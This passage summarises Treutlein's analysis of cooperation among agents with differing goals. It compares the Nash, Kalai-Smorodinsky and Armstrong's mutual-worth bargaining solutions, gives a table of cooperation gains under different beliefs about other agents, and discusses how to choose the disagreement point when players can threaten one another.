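Treutlein rejects Armstrong's mutual worth solution for the same reason. Armstrong argues that maximising a sum does better on average. Treutlein replies that every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum, including the outcomes of the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, so the argument does not favour Armstrong's weights. Agents can also apply the Nash solution to their expected utilities across all the partners they might have, instead of to each partnership separately.

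Treutlein prefers the Nash solution because it follows from a few plausible axioms, so agents who reason alike might all arrive at it. He notes that this is a judgment about how such agents think and that he has not proved it. He does prove that if all the agents expect the Nash solution, each has reason to play its part, but the same is true of any other outcome that is better for everyone than pursuing their own goals separately.

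The gains also depend on what each agent believes about the others. In Treutlein's model, two kinds of agent have equal resources, and each kind gets diminishing returns from spending on its own goals. The table shows how much they gain from cooperating rather than pursuing only their own goals.

| Share of others that each agent thinks have the other goals | Gain with square-root utilities | Gain with logarithmic utilities and a billion units of resources |
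|---|---|---|
| One half | 41% | 93% |
| One quarter | 5% | 30% |

With square-root utilities, halving the share cuts the gain by far more than half, because each agent expects fewer partners and each partner spends less on that agent's goals. Armstrong called this the "double decrease". It is less severe with logarithmic utilities, because an agent with large resources gives up very little by spending some of them on others.

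The disagreement point is harder to define here because there are no negotiations that could fail. The natural choice is the outcome if everyone pursues their own goals. In one of Treutlein's two-player examples, this gives payoffs of (3, 3), and the Nash solution from there is (4, 4). But the players could reason as if each had chosen the best threat. The second player can take an action that leads to (−3, 2), which lowers its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6. The Nash solution from that point is (2.5, 4.75), so the first player does worse than it would without cooperation.

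Treutlein doubts that threats should matter when nobody can make one, and thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to them. But leaving threats out does not solve the problem. In another of his examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues its own goals. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating with each other, which leaves the third with 5. No outcome gives the three players at least 8, 8 and 15 respectively, so any agreement that gives the third player at least 15 gives at least one of the other two less than 8.

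He suggests a different disagreement point for such cases. Each player's fallback would be the best it could do if the others made the efficient agreements with each other that left it worst off. The third player's fallback then drops from 15 to 5, even though nobody has threatened it.
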